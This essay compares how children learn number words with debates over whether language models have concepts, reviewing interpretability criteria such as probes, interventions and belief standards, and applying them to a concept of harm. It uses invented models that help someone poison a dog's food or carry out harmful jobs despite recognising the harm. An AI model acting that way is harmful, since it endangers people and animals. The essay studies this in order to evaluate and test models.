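O'Rear, McNeil and Kirkland (2020), in *Partial Knowledge in the Development of Number Word Understanding*, combined data on 191 preschoolers to see whether children at the same official level are alike. Those who correctly gave the number just above their level did better when tested again later than those who didn't. But they did worse than full knowers of that number on other tests of number words, so they weren't simply full knowers who had been misclassified.

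A single pass-or-fail mark could therefore mislead. If we fail the girl on "three", we miss a difference between her and the boy, but if we pass her because she gave three bananas when asked, we credit her with a meaning she hasn't fully learned. Her representation of "three" may be strong enough to produce the right answer but too weak to stop her from using it for "four".

If she gives three whenever she hears a word she doesn't know, and was right the first time by luck, she should be no readier than the boy to learn "three". In an earlier version of their analysis in *Evidence of Partial Number Word Knowledge on the Give-N Task*, O'Rear, McNeil and Kirkland compared children tested twice, two to five weeks apart, and took into account each child's starting level and how high the child could count. Partial knowledge still predicted progress for children who began as two-, three- or four-knowers,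 but not for one-knowers, perhaps because they take both "two" and "three" to mean "more than one". So the same answer can be a sign of partial knowledge in one child and not in another.

### Steps and slopes

These results seem to conflict with the idea that children learn number words in distinct steps. The best evidence for steps comes from *Number-knower levels in young children* (Lee and Sarnecka, 2011). Lee and Sarnecka asked 56 children for one, two, three, four, five, eight and ten toys, three times for each number, and compared two mathematical models of the children's answers.

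Both models start from children's tendency to give a few toys or all 15, whatever number they hear. In the stage model, a child knows the exact meanings of some number words and nothing about the rest. If she knows the word she hears, the right answer becomes about 23 times more likely relative to her usual habits. Any other number whose word she knows becomes about 23 times less likely. A three-knower, who knows only "one", "two" and "three", therefore avoids giving those numbers when asked for five toys, but otherwise follows her habits and may give all 15.

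In the continuous model, children know roughly what every number word means. Their answers cluster around the right number, more tightly for children who are better at estimating. This model cannot easily explain why a child would give 15 toys when asked for one.

The stage model fitted much better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored an average of 0.54, compared with 0.13 for the continuous model. The paper also reports a narrower gap, 0.53 to 0.38, among children who hadn't grasped the cardinal principle. The 0.38 can't be right if, as the paper also reports, no child scored above 0.25 under the continuous model.

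But the comparison tested only one kind of gradual learning, in which children have a rough idea of every number word at once. O'Rear and her co-authors found something narrower, partial knowledge of the next number word. A child could move gradually from one number word to the next and still know nothing about "eight".

Lee and Sarnecka gave the children a second task, in which they saw a picture briefly and had to say how many things were in it. The usual scoring put only 21 of the 56 children at the same level on both tasks. Much of this disagreement may come from differences between the tasks, since the second required children to speak and answer quickly, while the first required no speech and let them count. When the researchers modelled the two tasks together, allowing for different habits in each, a single level per child explained the answers of 46 children reasonably well.

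One of the other ten was a four-year-old who could count to ten in English, Spanish and Hebrew and had done almost perfectly on Give-N. Partway through the picture task, which came last, she began saying "one" for ten things and "eleven" for one, and the researchers think she was probably bored.

The final step, after "four", may also be less complete than it looks. Many versions of Give-N stop at five or six, on the assumption that a child who gets that far knows the rest. In *Continuity and Discontinuity in Children's Number Acquisition*, Rovero, Berkowitz and Shusterman re-coded earlier data from 229 children who had been classified as knowing the cardinal principle, and found that 19 of them, about 8%, had only partial knowledge of the larger numbers. The children had only one try at each of six, seven and eight, so some of the 19 may have made a mistake with a number they knew. In a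 new study with three tries at each number from five to eight, 11 of 144 children knew the words up to five, six or seven but no further, while 102 succeeded up to eight.

Rovero and colleagues think that children in this middle group have already realised that counting tells you how many there are, but must still extend the idea to larger numbers. The middle group did better than children at lower levels on a game where they had to touch their toes when told to touch their heads. Children who succeeded up to eight did better than the middle group on a memory test. The researchers think the first difference reflects a change in understanding and the second reflects building on it. With only 11 children in the middle group, this interpretation is tentative at best, but it describes how a fairly sudden insight could come before a slower extension.

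Gradual learning can also cause a sudden jump in performance. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, describe a network that learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. One set of connections had to carry information about the scale's weights to the internal units, and another had to use it to produce an answer. At first neither set was any use without the other, so learning was slow. As each improved, changes to the other helped more, and performance rose quickly before levelling out. The rule for adjusting the connections was the same throughout. Someone who tested the network only before and after the rise would see two stages, even though every change to the connections had been small. Munakata and McClelland acknowledge that the model may not capture everything about how children move between stages.

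### The last word rule

A child who counts five toy ducks and then answers "five" when asked how many there are may not understand counting. She may only have learned that people are pleased when she repeats the last word she said. The psychologist Karen Fuson and her colleagues called this the "last word rule".

Le Corre and colleagues describe several signs that a child is following it. Some children repeat the last word even after skipping ducks or saying the numbers in the wrong order. Others think that "five" is the name of the last duck. A child who has put out three toys when asked for five may "correct" her mistake by counting them "one, two, five".

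Miscounts can distinguish children who understand counting from those who only follow the rule of repeating the last word, because a child who understands has a reason not to trust the last word of a miscount. Wynn found that children who had grasped the cardinal principle repeated the last word after 84% of correct counts but only 28% of incorrect ones. Children at lower levels repeated it equally often after both, but only about 20% of the time, so many children who don't understand counting haven't learned the rule either.

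Give-N also shows when a child is only following the rule of repeating the last number word, because she has to produce the set herself. But producing a set is harder. The psychologist Rochel Gelman argued that children might understand counting and still fail because they have to remember the number while counting and gathering the toys. She thought the "how many?" question could also mislead children, since a child who has just counted aloud may think she is being asked because she made a mistake.

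Gelman designed an easier task, in which the experimenter shows a card with stickers on it, asks "What's on this card?" and helps the child count. About 60% of children aged two and a half succeeded with up to five stickers. To succeed, a child had to count with at most one mistake and give an answer that matched the last number word they had counted, on at least half the cards. A child who had only learned to recite the number words and repeat the last one could do that too, so the task doesn't require the concept.

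Gelman hadn't checked how the same children did on Give-N. Le Corre and colleagues gave two-, three- and four-year-olds both Give-N and easier tests, including the card task and one in which the children judged a puppet's counting. With a few exceptions, the children who failed Give-N also failed the easier tests. It seems that most of them failed because they did not yet understand how counting works, not because Give-N was too difficult.

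Tests of language models have the same weakness if every harmful request contains an obvious word such as "poison". Model A, which responded only to the word, would pass, even with a hundred more requests of the same kind. The test needs requests that are harmful without containing such a word, or harmless despite containing one.

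## Can a language model have concepts at all?

About half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey, reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. That question is closely related to whether a model can have concepts, and much of the disagreement is about what it takes to understand a word or have a concept.

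### What the system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that whether a language model can have concepts depends on what the system is for. To have the concept of a rash, a system must at least be able to represent rashes, and he holds that a designed system represents whatever it has to keep track of to do its job. A medical chatbot's job is to diagnose the user and recommend what to do. It has to keep track of the user's rash, because if it gets the rash wrong, it will probably get the diagnosis wrong too. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was designed to continue text, so it had to keep track of the word "rash" but not of actual rashes.

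GPT-3 got 64.3% of the questions right on one trivia test without seeing any examples first. Butlin argued that such answers don't show that it represented more than words, because a model can name the king of England before John just by registering that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He also argued that GPT-3 didn't gain a new function when people used it to answer questions, because only a purpose that shaped how something was made counts as its function. Using a dictionary as a doorstop, for example, doesn't make holding doors open its function.

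The models behind today's chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers train them further on example conversations and on people's rankings of their answers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding from a model's initial training on text prediction that it can only predict text. They report Mollo and Millière's reply to Butlin, which is that people's rankings favour accurate answers, so post-training selects internal states that help a model get facts right. This selection can give those states the function of carrying information about the world, even if the model has no camera or body.

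But if this reply is right, a model has only the functions that its training rewarded. If raters reward refusals of requests that look dangerous, training may select an internal state because it tracks what looks dangerous to raters, rather than who would get hurt.

Many models now act as agents. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists tools, external memory and closed-loop action among the things that shape current products. In closed-loop action, a system acts and receives the result as new input. On Butlin's account, it matters whether developers trained the model with the tools or added them afterwards. If they trained the model by checking whether the flight it booked exists, its function involves flights. If they only connected a finished model to a booking site, the product as a whole serves to book flights, but that purpose did not shape the network inside it.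 So some of today's agents probably meet his condition for some concepts, but we can't tell which without knowing how developers trained them.

### Meaning from relations

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. It might use "coconut" perfectly in conversation, but it couldn't pick out a coconut. They concluded that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings. Other philosophers and scientists doubt that contact with the world matters so much.

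Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. They use the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use smells as stamps. These would all be stamps because, roughly, the sender pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the concept of a stamp consists mainly of its relations to payment, letters and delivery, so a model that has learned those relations has learned much of the concept. They treat reference as a further part of a concept's role, which some concepts don't need.

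For Piantadosi and Hill, having a concept is a matter of degree, with no sharp step from a meaningless concept to a meaningful one. The word "water" already had a meaning before people discovered that water is H₂O, and the discovery added connections to "hydrogen" and "oxygen". Piantadosi and Hill expect models' concepts to grow richer in the same way.

They think a model can learn these relations from text because people used their concepts to write it, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of how colours are arranged, such as which ones are close to each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a match doesn't show that a model represents the thing in question, since models with similar internal arrangements may be responding to different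 properties of their input.

Millière and Buckner raise a more basic objection. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed this theory of meaning, required a concept's role to connect what a thinker senses with what it does, and language models have no straightforward equivalent of either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, add that relations alone don't determine which things are related. An electrical switch that turns on only when both of its inputs are on follows the rules for "and" perfectly, but nobody thinks it has the concept of conjunction, so following those rules doesn't show that a model has the concept either.

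The switch has so few connections that many subjects would fit them. A concept of harm is linked to injury, consent, victims and antidotes, and few other subjects would fit the whole pattern. But Burge's two men have different concepts even though their ideas form exactly the same pattern, so a model's internal relations may not determine which concept it has.

### Can a model defer to experts?

Butlin thought a chatbot could defer to its users as Burge's patient defers to his doctor. Suppose a chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it calls a user's felt-tip scribble a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it stops calling scribbles tattoos. Butlin would say the chatbot can have the concept of a tattoo despite the mistake, if it tends to adjust its usage to match people who know better.

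Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this sort of view. One of their targets is an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen about a woman called Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models get their words from us in the same way.

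Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If Kripke hears the emperor Napoleon's name and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is not talking about the emperor when he uses it for the aardvark. To defer, a speaker must intend to keep using the word as others do. The speaker needn't be able to put this intention into words, but they argue that a model can't have even an intention of that kind. Its training teaches it only which tokens tend to follow which, and it gives "bat" the same list of numbers whether the text is about cricket or caves.

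The point about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that later layers use the surrounding words to tell a riverbank from a financial bank. The argument from training is harder to answer, though it again depends on how much post-training changes what a model's internal states are for.

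Other philosophers think models can refer to things without intentions. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design takes the place of intentions, since developers build it to continue patterns of past usage, and that Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough. But even if a model's words do refer to things, the model may not have the corresponding concepts, just as a photocopier can copy *Silent Spring*, a book about pesticides, without having a concept of a pesticide.

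Burge's patient not only repeats a word but also gives up a belief because someone who should know tells him it is wrong. To test whether a model defers in this way, we could give it true and false corrections, posing as an expert in some cases and a confused user in others, and see whether it responds differently. If it accepts every correction, it is agreeing with whatever it is told rather than deferring to experts. For "harm", it is also unclear who the experts are. A model that follows its developer's rules about harmful requests is deferring about company policy, which may differ from what hurts people.

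### Substitutes for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, accepts that networks contain something that functions like a concept, but doubts that it is one. He calls it a functional concept proxy. Part of a network is a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as a concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set. He says an automatic door with an electric eye "presumably" has a proxy for a person, although an engineer put it there. Deep neural networks are special because they develop their own proxies.

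Boge uses a modest idea of a concept, one that animals can meet, to avoid ruling networks out by definition. For example, a dog might treat a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. This dog can recombine its ideas, much as the Generality Constraint requires. Concepts can also grow by connecting to others. A student starting a course on epigenetics may know only that it sounds like genetics, and then link it to diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that networks can extend their proxies for concepts like this, because they are usually trained on a single fixed objective.

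This reason has become weaker. Developers now train a model in several stages with different objectives, and many models process images as well as text, which Boge said would make it easier to defend the claim that they have concepts.

Boge's definition of a proxy also fits what many people have. The girl who gave three bananas for both "three" and "four" has something that works like the concept of three on one task and not on another, yet nobody would say she has only a substitute for a concept. To distinguish her from a network, Boge has to rely on how networks fail. He expects their proxies to lack connections that a concept would have, and to have connections to meaningless things, as when a slight alteration to an image makes a network misclassify it. A proxy isn't always worse than a concept, since a network could succeed by tracking some feature of the data for which no human has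 a concept yet.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz look inside models for evidence and find three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before.

Conceptual understanding comes from features that connect different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, including a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's. The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show how much the model's ordinary reasoning about the bridge depends on the feature.

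State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. After the edit, the model also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower, though the researchers hadn't edited that answer.

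A model can also keep track of facts that change. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without ever seeing a board. Researchers trained a probe for each of the 64 squares, and the probes could read the position almost perfectly from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to alter a square, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

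This is awkward for Butlin, because the model was trained only to continue a sequence, and it learned to represent a board. He could reply that the moves completely determine the position, so the "board" may be just a useful summary of the sequence. Medical text is different, because the words a patient types don't determine whether she has a rash.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so that 55 + 71 makes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle, so the sums wrap around automatically. As in the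 balance-scale network, the change behind the jump in performance was gradual, because the rule had been forming before accuracy rose.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz find that large models usually run several mechanisms side by side and combine the results. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the answer at roughly 92 and others that computed its last digit, which together gave 95. Even Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to come from a collection of local rules, some of which apply only when a player has just moved to a particular square.

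The mechanisms can also conflict. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on logic puzzles in which a model had a mechanism that followed the logic correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to whether the statements were believable outweighed it. A model could fail a test of harm for the same reason, even if it has a mechanism that identifies who would get hurt. It might still help with the dog's food because several other mechanisms detected nothing alarming in the wording.

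Beckmann and Queloz reject some critics' view that a system without simple, unifying principles doesn't understand anything. They think people rely on a few principles partly because they can't hold a thousand separate rules in mind. A model can, so understanding may not require simple principles. But a collection of separate rules is harder to trust than a single rule, because each may cover only the cases it developed for.

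### Labels for stored information

Working memory, the small amount of information we can hold in mind at once, is also central to Shea's theory of concepts. He thinks that a concept is a label that we can combine with others in working memory, and that gives us "access to a large body of stored information" (*Concepts as plug & play devices*, 2022). Fisher's *Distinctively Human*, part of a Brains blog symposium on Shea's work, uses lavender as an example. We can reason that lavender is a purple plant, so some plants are purple. We can also use the same concept to imagine how lavender would look by the front door and how the bees would sound.

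Fisher concludes that language models don't have concepts in this sense. They can't see or smell lavender, so they can't imagine seeing or smelling it, and they don't seem to have a long-term memory for storing facts about it. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

Her point about memory doesn't fit the evidence that models store facts in their weights. Her point about the senses is stronger, though some models now process pictures and sound. But a person who has never been able to smell can still have the concept of lavender, so it must be possible to have a concept while missing some information about it. It is hard to say how much can be missing, partly because it is unclear which information belongs to a concept, an objection raised in *Concepts at the Interface*, a review of Shea's book of the same name.

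In the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), Rogers starts from behaviour instead, and proposes studying models with methods developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. Rogers suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural thinker, which side-by-side mechanisms would help to explain. But Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which models showed a human pattern, reasoning better when the logical answer was also believable.

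### Differences of degree and of kind

These positions disagree about whether having a concept comes in degrees, and about whether a model that falls short of having one does so in the same way a child does.

| Position | Is having a concept all-or-nothing? | How does a model compare with a child? |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Yes, though understanding can be incomplete | Can share the concept, but knows facts without the experience |
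| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Yes, and models have none | No partial concept to compare |
| Fisher, applying Shea | She treats it as a test that models fail | Lacks the senses that a child's concepts draw on |
| Piantadosi and Hill | No | Has a less rich concept of the same kind |
| Boge | A proxy can do part of the work but isn't a concept | Has something different in kind |
| Beckmann and Queloz | No, understanding has tiers | Understands in a different way |
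| Rogers | Left open | Succeeds and fails in different patterns |

Butlin's position implies that a model can share a concept with us and still understand it in an unusual way. For example, a medical chatbot might know more than most doctors about the causes of headaches without ever having had one, whereas a child knows what a headache feels like long before she learns what causes it.

A difference in kind matters more to people who test models than a difference in degree, because it affects what they can infer from one result about another. Children learn number words in order, so a psychologist who finds that a girl understands "three" can assume that she understands "two". Nobody has found such an order for the concept of harm in language models. A model that can explain why a poison is dangerous may use one mechanism for that and another to decide whether to help someone buy it, so we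 may learn little about the second by testing the first.

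## What evidence would show that a network has a concept?

*Representation in large language models* uses the example of a driver to show that behaviour alone can't settle whether a language model works from internal representations. Maha is driving home from work by a route she knows by heart when her partner calls and asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, but she could also have tried every road or followed a rule that happens to work in her town, such as taking every right turn. Coming home alone wouldn't have shown that she had no map, because roadworks could have blocked the way.

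Several researchers have proposed criteria that also require evidence from inside the model. Most of these criteria are for representation or belief, so a model that meets them has at most part of what it needs to have a concept.

### Active and needed

Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a model represents a concept that the model has learned if it meets two conditions:

1. Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
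2. Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's functional role in the model's predictions.

Part of a network would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added numbers, and if removing it left the network unable to solve common addition problems. A researcher could test a harm feature the same way by recording its activity while the model reads harmful requests, then removing it and checking whether the model still refuses them and can still say who might get hurt.

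Taken literally, both conditions are too easy to meet. A feature that is always active is active for every harmful request, so the test needs harmless requests too. Removing a layer that the model needs for reading English would also stop it from recognising harm, so the researcher has to check that unrelated abilities survive.

Freiesleben uses "represents" the way we say the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's laws, so a network could meet his conditions without having anything like a thought. He adds that models usually represent things only approximately. He reviewed the evidence that single units represent human concepts and found that the units often respond only weakly to the concept and don't share its functional role.

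### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds the possibility of error. She says that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets these criteria:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input in the task.

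A probe can test for information, which comes in amounts. One common measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about harm − uncertainty about harm once we know the feature

Suppose half of all requests are harmful, so our uncertainty about each one is one bit, as with a coin toss. If 90% of requests are harmful when a feature fires and 10% when it doesn't, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of information. If the figures are 51% and 49%, it carries about 0.0003 bits. *Representation in large language models* requires only that this amount be above zero, so even the weaker feature would pass this part of the test.

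A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts, partly because the probe may compute some of that information itself. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) raise this worry in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* about Othello-GPT, a model whose activations probes can use to predict the board position. In principle, a probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and work out the position from them.

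To test for use, a researcher removes the information and sees whether the model does worse at the task. Ideally, this leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, though Harding accepts that real experiments only approximate this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on a model that judged how sentences were logically related. The interventions were far more selective and showed that only a few places in the model stored the information in a way that affected its output.

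A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations and checking whether the model does better. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would change the activations until a probe classified "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, it had probably misrepresented the word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a real experiment in which changing a model's information about singular and plural subjects made the model more accurate.

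Model A, the invented model that refuses only requests containing the word "poison", helps someone put something in a dog's food because the request doesn't use the word, and refuses a vet whose request does. If the model has misrepresented how harmful the two requests are, moving its activations towards "harmful" should make it refuse the first, and moving them towards "harmless" should make it help the vet. But a direction that only switched refusals on and off would have the same effects. If the direction carries information about harm, moving the activations along it should also change the model's answer when someone asks who could get hurt.

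*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representation should help explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. But someone with an accurate map of Toronto will keep getting lost if they line it up with south instead of north, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well if they stay on the highways. We can't explain either result without knowing how the person uses the map.

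This is a good objection to Harding's reason for the criterion, but not to the criterion itself. The highway map misrepresents the side streets even if the driver never finds out. In a later version of her paper, Harding also says that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. The criterion is also useful when the concept is harm. Without a standard of error, we couldn't say that Model A was wrong about the vet, only that it had correctly detected the word "poison".

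*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. By her criteria, activations might represent harm only for the task of screening requests. But a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two parts of the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This matters even more for concepts, since whoever has a concept can use it for many purposes. Researchers can still use Harding's tests, but they need to repeat them on many tasks and see how often the model relies on the same activations.

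### Criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions under which a model's internal state would count as a belief. The state must mark sentences as true or false and meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy isn't enough on its own, because truth tends to correlate with other properties, such as being easy to check online, in any practical set of test sentences. In one case, probes that scored over 80% on common facts fell to 40–60% when the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

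Coherence means that the state labels related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same label. Its labels should also be consistent for sentences joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the state should mark exactly one of the two as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also be coherent.

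Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein require this largely for practical reasons, since it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects they hadn't used to train the probe. They accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single internal representation of them.

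Use means that the model tends to use the state as a belief when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then pushes the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence of use. Most beliefs are harder to test because their effect on behaviour depends on what else is going on in the model. For example, someone can use a true belief either to tell the truth or to deceive.

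A concept is a component of a belief, so these requirements need adapting. For the concept of harm, accuracy would mean separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Coherence would mean treating "Anna poisoned Ben's dog" and "Anna gave Ben's dog poison" alike, but treating "Anna stopped someone poisoning Ben's dog" differently. Uniformity would mean representing poisonings, frauds and embarrassing photographs with the same direction. Uniformity seems optional, since a model could use a separate mechanism for each kind of harm and still reason well about all of them, though the model would be harder to monitor.

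### How each criterion can be partly met

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet each of their requirements to varying degrees, and that the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. The other criteria allow partial success too. The results in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Experiment | A partial result for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation, information or accuracy | Read a feature or probe on harmful and harmless requests | It is right about 80% of them |
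| Functional role or use | Remove the feature and repeat the task | Refusals of harmful requests fall from 90% to 50% |
| Misrepresentation | Correct the feature where the model made a mistake | The correction fixes 6 mistakes out of 10 |
| Coherence | Reword, negate and combine the sentences | The feature copes with rewording but not negation |
| Uniformity | Try the same direction on other kinds of harm | It works for poison and weapons but not fraud |

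As Harding words it, misrepresentation is either possible or not, so only the result of the test comes in degrees.

### Information that a system could use, and information that it does use

These researchers don't all mean the same thing by "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and sorts their uses into three levels.

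At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The signals leaving a person's eye, for example, contain enough information to identify a cat, but the brain has to reorganise it before a simple decoder could pick out the cat. At Level 3, the state must affect what happens later in the system.

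A simple probe tests a Level 2 claim. *Representation in large language models* compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, so if a small probe can extract the information, the much larger model probably could. But an adult might succeed where the child fails, so a probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success.

Baker and colleagues think that the levels suit different research, not that higher levels are more correct. At Level 1, though, no response counts as an error. People often see faces in electrical sockets. If a brain area responded in the same way to faces and sockets, it would accurately represent "face or socket" at Level 1. To call its response to a socket a mistake, we have to assume that its job is to find faces. Level 2 allows that assumption, but can't settle disagreements about what a system's job is.

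Level 3 evidence can leave the content unclear too. Scientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still debate what that response represents. We can ask the same question about a direction that controls a model's refusals.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish misrepresentation from misuse. Someone wearing glasses that distort space may reach to one side of a cup even though their visual system still contains good information about where the cup is. Likewise, Model A might help with the dog's food because it didn't represent the harm, or because it did but the representation had no effect on its reply. Strengthening a harm feature might make the model refuse if the feature was weak, but would probably do little if the feature was already strong.

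### Which claims need interventions?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher rung. The paper's main example is refusal.

| Rung | Question | What the answer can support | What it can't support |
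|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusals? | Refusal is readable from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism for refusal, or it will work against new tricks |
| Counterfactual | When a user tricked the model into answering, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in that case | The same change would work for other requests |

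Without changing the model, a developer can show that a probe catches 95% of harmful requests in a certain kind of data, but they need to intervene on the model to show that it uses the information the probe detects.

Even a successful intervention may not show that a direction represents a concept. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, the researcher can control politeness, but the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the change may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on different kinds of data, is specific to the concept, and combines in the right way with the model's other computations.

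In a pilot study of 50 papers, 99 of 185 claims (53.5%) had wording that could imply more than the method supported. A language model originally classified the claims, with some human checks. The share falls to 47% if we excuse conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

Joshi and colleagues' coding scheme may be too strict. It puts "This feature represents the concept of deception" on the counterfactual rung, whereas Harding's criteria allow interventions to support a claim about representation. The scheme puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung too, although Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that an intervention could help settle whether a model encodes a concept. The study shows that these words are ambiguous, and Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from it that half the findings are wrong.

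### Two models with the same average

Since mastery of a concept involves several abilities, an average score can hide which ones a model lacks.

Suppose two hypothetical models, C and D, take four tests. The first three use the same 100 requests, half of them harmful. In the recognition test, the models classify each request as harmful or harmless. In the inference test, they answer a question about each request, such as who would get hurt or what would prevent the harm. In the action test, they receive the requests as jobs and must carry out the harmless ones and decline the rest. The transfer test contains 100 new tasks of all three types in settings unlike those in training, such as operating the controls of a greenhouse.

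| Test | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 95 | 70 |
| Inference | 90 | 70 |
| Use in action | 50 | 75 |
| Transfer to new settings | 45 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Model C would get the same score for action if it carried out every request. It judged 95 requests correctly but mishandled 50, so it mishandled at least 45 that it had judged correctly. Model D misjudged 30 requests and mishandled 25, so misjudgment could explain all of its wrong actions. Better training in recognising harm might fix Model D, but it would do little for Model C, which usually recognises harm already but fails to act on it.

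The average also depends on how many tests of each kind we include. If we add a second recognition test with the same scores as the first, Model C leads 75 to 70. If we add a second action test instead, Model D leads 71 to 66.

A company sorting messages for a human reviewer should choose Model C. A laboratory using an agent to order its chemicals would be safer with Model D, though it should probably use neither. Someone who saw only the recognition scores would choose Model C for both jobs.

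### Can a graded claim be refuted?

If concepts come in degrees, the claim that a model has one may seem impossible to refute. If Model C declines to order a poison, a defender of the claim can say that it has more of the concept of harm, and if it orders the poison, that it has less.

This is a fair objection to the claim that Model C has the concept "to some degree", which predicts almost nothing. But researchers can choose the tests and pass marks beforehand. They might predict that Model C will decline at least 90 of 100 harmful jobs in unfamiliar settings while carrying out at least 90 of 100 harmless ones. They might also predict that removing its harm feature will at least halve its refusals of harmful jobs without lowering its arithmetic score by more than two points. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false, so they would answer Freiesleben's complaint that machine-learning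 researchers often offer anecdotes about concepts instead of testable hypotheses.

Claims about internal states can fail in the same way. Baker and colleagues point out that if someone says a layer holds certain information in a certain format, we can test the claim by building a decoder for that format. If the decoder fails, the information may still be there in another format, so the researcher has to name the format in advance. The researcher also has to decide in advance how much each test counts, because anyone who chose afterwards could rank either Model C or Model D higher.

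All-or-nothing claims need the same precautions. Someone who claims that a model simply has the concept of harm can blame every failure on a confusing prompt. Gelman similarly suggested that children who failed the Give-N task might understand counting but find the task too hard.

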